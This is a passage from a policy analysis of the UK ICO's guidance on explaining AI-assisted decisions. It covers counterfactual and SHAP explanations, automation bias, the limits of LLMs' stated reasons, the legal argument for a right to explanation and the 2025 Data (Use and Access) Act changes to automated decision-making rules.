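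The most serious challenge is a mathematical result from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have produced the result to a less complex set. They proved that SHAP explanations are not informative when the model could be any decision tree, and that counterfactuals are not informative when it could be any smooth function. The explanations become informative if the organisation can also guarantee that the tree is shallow or that the function changes slowly. They conclude that without such guarantees current tools are meaningless for auditing and regulation.

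That goes too far for the person refused a loan. She learns one true thing about the model from a correct counterfactual, and that may be all she needs. But she can't safely generalise from it. A black box that would approve her at £57,600 might still refuse her at £60,000. She knows the bank's formula wouldn't do this, because it is monotonic. The proof therefore supports the ICO's preference for interpretable models more than it undermines the guidance as a whole.

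### Turning the output into reasons

The ICO's *Task 4* asks organisations to translate the model's logic into everyday language. The bank might write:

> We refused your application because our model put your chance of repaying at about 12%, and we need at least 35%. Without your missed payment, the figure would have been about 38% and we would have approved the loan. With the missed payment, you would have needed to earn about £57,600. If our record of the missed payment is wrong, please tell us. You can also ask a member of staff to look at the decision again.

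The letter describes how the model scored her. It doesn't claim that a missed payment causes people to default, or that a pay rise would make her more reliable. The ICO warns that most of these models find correlations, which may be accidental, may have a hidden cause, or may not apply to the person concerned.

The guidance gives the example of a job candidate who spent several years caring full-time for family. A model rejects the candidate because it has found a strong correlation between long periods of unemployment and poor performance at work. Even if the explanation reports that reason accurately, it may not be a good reason to reject this candidate. The implementer, or whoever reviews an automated decision after a challenge, has to consider whether the correlation should apply to someone with this history, and weigh the other evidence. The ICO acknowledges that no simple technical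 tool can do this.

The ICO wants implementers to pick out the correlations that reasonably explain the outcome, but the most reasonable factor may not be the one that most influenced the model's prediction. In another of the ICO's examples, a model predicts that a non-smoker has a high chance of lung cancer, and the doctor identifies family history as a strong cause. If the model had relied mainly on something else, the patient would hear a sensible medical reason but not the weaker one behind the prediction. An organisation can avoid this by telling people separately which factors the model used and what the member of staff concluded.

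### Whether staff will disagree with the model

All this depends on implementers who are willing to overrule an output. The ICO's *Task 5* tells organisations to train these staff in the basics of machine learning, the uncertainty in its results and the difference between a statistical pattern and an individual. Training should also cover two opposite errors. In decision-automation bias, staff trust the system too much, stop checking its output against other evidence and eventually lose the skill to do so. In automation-distrust bias, they trust it too little and ignore output that would have helped.

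The ICO cites no evidence that such training works. It also says automation bias can arise because staff may worry about being held liable for going against the system, a worry that better knowledge won't remove. Its remedy is strong accountability, but this could make the bias worse if managers question staff only when they overrule the model.

Zerilli and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, recommend acting earlier, with a checklist for the people who buy systems for public bodies. They warn that an official who defers to a system may break the law by giving up a discretion they are required to exercise. A checklist might keep out systems that staff are likely to defer to, but it wouldn't show whether staff defer to the systems that are bought. The bank could find out by adding cases with outputs it knows to be wrong to its staff's work and counting how many they catch.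 The ICO's list of suggested records includes the training staff received, but no such test.

### Presenting the explanation

In the ICO's *Task 6*, the organisation decides what to tell people, how and when. The ICO recommends layering the explanations, with the priority ones first and the rest behind a link, a tab or a further page, to avoid overwhelming people. The organisation should also treat the explanation as the start of a conversation, and let people discuss the decision with a competent human being.

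Before it decides, the bank can tell applicants how it tested its model, who is responsible, which of their data it will use and what a refusal would mean for them. It could also let them try different incomes and payment records in a simulation. It has to wait until after the decision to explain why it refused this applicant, how it treated similar people and whether the system worked properly in her case.

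An accurate explanation may still do little to help someone contest a decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure, proposed by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, that uses a form of SHAP to choose the main reasons to give refused borrowers. In an invented case, late payments add 3 to the log-odds of default and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only in combination, so the procedure assigns 2 to each. A notice limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

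If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the borrower no reason to check it. The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. It's a good argument for the ICO's advice to combine tools, and for showing people the data behind a decision as well as the top reasons. Shanklin and colleagues also argue for comparing a refused borrower with someone who only just qualified, because a comparison with an ideal customer wouldn't tell her where she fell short.

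### Roles, records and bought-in systems

In Part 3 of the guidance, the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* describes five main roles, which one or two people may share in a small organisation:

- The product manager sets the requirements for the system, including what it must be able to explain, and looks after it until the organisation retires it.
- The AI development team collects the data, builds and tests the model, and extracts explanations from it.
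- The implementer combines the output with other evidence and decides.
- The compliance team, including the data protection officer, checks that the system follows the law and internal policy.
- Senior management has overall responsibility, and should seek assurances from the product manager that the system is explainable enough.

The ICO's *Policies and procedures* advises writing these duties down. A policy sets out the rules and the reasons for them, and a procedure sets out how staff should follow those rules. They should cover every stage from the first impact assessment and the choice of model to the delivery of explanations, as well as staff training. They should also name an owner who monitors compliance. The ICO expects more detail for systems that have more impact or that people are less likely to expect.

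The organisation also needs an audit trail. For each explanation, the bank might record a reference number, the time and a link to what it told the customer. The ICO's *Documentation* adds records of why the bank chose its model, how it tested the model, which explanation tools it used and what changed in each version. Version records matter because a customer may complain months later, when a newer model would give a different answer. The ICO presents the list as suggestions, and a system that recommends groceries needs far fewer records than one that screens job applicants.

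An organisation that buys a system still has these duties. As controller, it is primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an appropriate explanation and for checking that the vendor has taken the necessary steps. The vendor should train its staff and supply evidence. If an off-the-shelf product can't explain its results, the ICO suggests that the buyer may need another model alongside it.

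This makes it clear to the customer who is responsible, but the buyer may lack the access it needs to explain the product's decisions. A second model that imitates the product's outputs has the fidelity problems already described, and the buyer can't measure them unless the vendor lets it run many test cases. A bank buying such a product therefore has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can insist on testing rights, notice of new versions and information about the training data.

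### Large language models

The ICO applies its guidance to all machine learning but focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict an outcome such as loan default. The parts about people and procedures also apply fairly easily to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Whatever the model, someone must answer for the decision, keep records and discuss it with the person affected.

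The rule on choosing a model also applies to LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, and one that ranks CVs uses social data, so the ICO advises organisations to avoid this sort of system for that purpose. An employer could follow the rule more closely by using the LLM only to extract facts from a CV, such as years of experience, and then scoring those facts with an interpretable model. The applicant could then see the extracted facts and correct them.

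Supplementary explanation tools are harder to transfer from loan models to models that assess CVs. A loan model may have a dozen inputs, but a CV has hundreds of words whose meanings depend on one another. The tools work by removing or replacing parts of the input, and a CV with missing words may be unlike anything the model normally handles.

An LLM will also readily give reasons for its own output, but these are a poor substitute. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish plausibility, whether an explanation seems reasonable to a reader, from faithfulness, whether it reflects how the model reached its result. A coherent explanation can misrepresent that process. The bank's letter comes from the same formula that produced the score, whereas an LLM's stated reason is more generated text, with no guarantee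 that it matches how the model produced its original output.

The ICO partly anticipated this. Its annexe covers "self-explaining" systems, such as an image classifier with a second component that writes a sentence about each result. It warns that these systems can mislead or falsely reassure people, especially if they seem human, and advises organisations to state the uncertainty and leave out humanlike features, which is difficult to do with a chatbot.

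An employer can at least test a stated reason. If an LLM rejects a candidate and cites a gap in employment, the employer can remove the gap from the CV and run it again several times, since the output may vary. If the model still rejects the candidate, the gap alone didn't decide the outcome, and the employer shouldn't tell the candidate that it did. If the model now accepts the candidate, that is weaker evidence that the gap was the reason, because the edit may have changed more than the gap. The employer would have to repeat the test for every reason it wanted to give.

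## Legal force, influence and present standing

Data protection law determines whether that employer owes the candidate any reasons. The guidance creates no duties of its own, but its legal chapter, the ICO's *Legal framework*, argues that existing law already requires explanations. It argues for a right to an explanation of certain solely automated decisions, and for a looser expectation of one for every AI-assisted decision.

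### The argument for a right to explanation

The right would apply to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or a welfare claim. The ICO and the Turing made the argument in 2020, when Article 22 of the GDPR still governed these decisions in the UK. It has five steps:

1. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information.
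2. Article 22 lets a person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
3. A person can't do this effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.
4. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.
5. A right to an explanation is therefore implicit in Articles 15 and 22.

A recital is one of the opening paragraphs that set out a law's purpose. The ICO accepts that recitals aren't legally binding, but it treats this one as evidence of what the articles mean.

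Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the recital. The European Parliament's 2014 draft put the right to an explanation in a binding article, but the final regulation kept it only in the recital. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the EU had therefore left the right out deliberately. They also took "the logic involved" to mean only how a system works in general, because Articles 13 and 14 usually apply when an organisation collects the data, before it has made a decision that it could explain, and Article 15 uses the same words.

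The drafting history is weaker evidence than it looks, since negotiators may drop a phrase they think other words already cover. The wording of Article 15 is a better objection, but a person can use that article after the decision, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. A refused borrower who learns only that the bank's model considers income and payment history can ask someone to review the decision, but she doesn't know what to challenge.

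The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Without one, people could not fully use their right to contest the decision. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

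UK courts need not follow EU rulings made after 2020, including this judgment, but may take them into account. A British judge could well find it persuasive, because the UK kept the phrase about meaningful information. But the UK has since replaced Article 22, so the judge would have to apply the reasoning to different provisions.

### Decisions that involve a person

The ICO relies on the general principles of data protection for decisions in which a human takes a meaningful part. It argues that giving someone no explanation may limit their autonomy, which is unlikely to be fair, and that an organisation is unlikely to be transparent if it hides how and why it reached a decision. An organisation must also be able to show that it treated people properly, which it can do partly by giving them explanations and keeping a record. The ICO concludes that, whatever the type of decision, "data protection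 law still expects you to explain it".

The argument for this conclusion shows that saying nothing would probably be unlawful, but not that everyone is entitled to the reasons for the decision made about them. The ICO asks for an explanation of the decision or information about it under the fairness principle, and for an explanation "in some form" under transparency. It calls an explanation only "one way" to show compliance under accountability. A bank could therefore tell customers that a model helps its staff assess loans, list the records the model uses, and claim to have followed all three principles without telling any applicant why it refused them.

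UK law is more explicit in Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a person ask the intelligence services for "knowledge of the reasoning underlying the processing" when the services apply the results of that processing to that person. This right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, although a national security exemption may defeat a request. Parliament could have given bank customers and job applicants a similar right when it rewrote Article 22 in 2025, but it confined the new safeguards to solely automated decisions.

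The ICO also cites the Equality Act 2010 and judicial review, through which people can challenge the decisions of public bodies in court. An explanation can help an organisation show that it didn't discriminate or act irrationally. That makes it prudent to explain decisions, but it doesn't give each person a right to an explanation.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, indicates how much depends on this wider argument. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making solely automated significant decisions, and among large businesses the figure was 10%. In financial services, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but 2% were fully autonomous. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" because staff stay involved. If these descriptions are right, the stronger legal right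 covers few decisions.

They may well be wrong. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Several did not know or acknowledge this, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A business that doesn't recognise its own automated decisions won't report them in a survey, so the 1% figure is probably too low.

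### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025 and replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, gives 5 February 2026 as the date the new articles took effect and notes that the change isn't retroactive, so the old article still governs earlier decisions.

| | Article 22, as the 2020 guidance describes it | Articles 22A to 22D |
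|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Forbidden, with some exceptions | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| When the safeguards apply | When an exception allows the decision | Whenever an organisation makes such a decision |
| What the safeguards are | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

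The ICO described the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. An employer that wanted software alone to reject applicants used to need explicit consent, a contract that made this necessary, or legal authority. It can now consider other grounds, including its own legitimate interests. The law still strictly limits the use of special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

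The 2020 text is therefore out of date where it describes a general right not to be subject to these decisions, and where it attaches the safeguards only to exceptions. It also refers in one place to decisions made "without any human involvement", whereas the test under the new law is whether the involvement was meaningful. In its draft guidance on the new articles, the ICO interprets this as an active review before the decision takes effect, so a manager who approves every rejection without looking wouldn't be meaningfully involved. The 2020 account of solely automated decisions by the police also needs updating, because the Act rewrote those rules.

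People lost the default protection against solely automated decisions but gained a firmer legal basis for explanations. The 2020 argument for a right to explanation relied on inference from several articles and a recital. Article 22C now directly requires organisations to give people information about the decisions they have made. It doesn't use the word "explanation", so it could be read to require very little, perhaps only notice that a computer made the decision.

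The ICO reads it more generously. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft guidance calls for information specific to the decision and its actual outcome. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), by another law firm, Stevens & Bolton, takes the draft to make explainability a legal requirement. The draft's chapter *What rights do people have?* also warns organisations against overly technical descriptions of algorithms, much as the EU court did. A regulator's reading doesn't bind the courts, and the ICO could still change it before finalising the guidance.

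### The guidance in late 2026

After the Act became law, the ICO added a notice to *Explaining decisions made with AI* to tell readers that it was reviewing the guidance and might change it. The ICO was still relying on the guidance on 8 October 2026, when it asked for evidence about AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO listed the guidance as one of four existing texts it was building on.

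The ICO's newer draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers only Articles 22A to 22D, so it doesn't replace the 2020 guidance for decisions where staff take a meaningful part. The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). Arnold & Porter expected a final version that summer, but the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November.

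A statutory code may eventually have more effect than either text. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code to facilitate automated decision making* reports that in June 2025 the ICO promised to publish one within a year, covering "transparency and explainability", bias, and people's rights. The legal duty to write it came later, through regulations that ministers made on 16 April 2026 and that took effect on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code must cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decisions, and include advice on children's data. Arnold & Porter doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027.

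In April 2026 the minister Ian Murray told a parliamentary committee that the code would provide non-binding guidance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the regulator in enforcement. These accounts can both be true, because an organisation wouldn't break the law merely by departing from the code, but might have to persuade a judge that it had complied with the law in some other way. Courts and the regulator don't have to take the 2020 guidance into account.

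The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's role and powers are the same, but a board whose members share responsibility now holds all the powers that the law used to give to one person, the Information Commissioner. Its initials are also the same in practice, since it published the November advertising report as the "Information Commission's Office".

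### Evidence of influence

After the guidance's first year, the ICO consulted 56 organisations, including small firms, public bodies and established technology companies, that used AI and personal data to make decisions about customers. In *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (Hackston, 2021), the ICO reported that these organisations found the guidance useful and clear, and that it was having "a material impact" on those who took part. But the ICO was asking about its own publication. It also gave no example of an organisation that had chosen a different model or rewritten its letters to customers, so the review is better evidence that readers liked the guidance than that they followed it.

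The Turing built Leslie and Briggs's 2021 workbook around the guidance. In January 2025, the UK government added a listing to its website that describes the guidance and links to it. David Leslie of the Turing also sent the full text to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. These examples show that the guidance has circulated, but not how many organisations explain their decisions differently as a result, or whether NIST adopted its ideas.

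The ICO's recruitment research comes closer to showing what organisations do. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, the research found critical deficiencies in safeguards, risk assessments and transparency. Recruitment is one of the main examples in the 2020 guidance, so these findings are disappointing almost six years later. They don't prove that the guidance failed, because the employers might have done even worse without it, and few may have followed it closely. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare organisations that used the guidance with similar ones that didn't, or compare organisations' explanations before and after they adopted it.

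### Burden and enforcement

The organisations in the first-year review complained that the guidance was too long, as had been said in the original consultation. Some also thought its level of detail suited large organisations better than small ones, especially small ones without the skills to build and support an AI system themselves. Hackston replied that the ICO had summarised the main points separately, would add case studies, and offered small firms further help on its website.

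These replies address the effort of reading the guidance more than the effort of following it. A small recruitment agency can read a summary in a few minutes, but it still can't explain a ranking if the software company won't tell it how the product works. The guidance's voluntary status and emphasis on context help the agency more, because they allow it to keep fewer records for a less serious decision. It can also choose simpler software.

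In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised how AI law in general divides responsibility. It found that powerful developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The guidance is open to a similar criticism, because it puts the main responsibility for explanations on the organisation that buys the system. A rejected applicant needs one organisation to answer her, but that organisation could do so more easily if vendors had a legal duty to help.

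Because the guidance is voluntary, it spares small firms some work but is hard to enforce. Breaking data protection law can cost an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but ignoring the guidance carries no penalty unless the organisation also breaks the law. A person affected by a solely automated decision can rely on Article 22C. If a member of staff took a meaningful part in the decision, the person affected has to rely on broad principles that an organisation could claim to satisfy without giving them reasons.

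She may also struggle to get the regulator to act. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action. The dispute is about data protection complaints generally, not explanations of AI decisions, but it matters here because a complaint is the obvious step for someone who can't afford to go to court.

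A statutory code could narrow the gap between good practice and legal duty, particularly if it specifies what people should be told about decisions in which staff take part. But it might not be able to include everything in the 2020 guidance. The ICO could include advice on wider social and environmental effects in the guidance because nobody had to comply with it. That advice would be harder to justify in a code about the use of personal data that courts have to consider.
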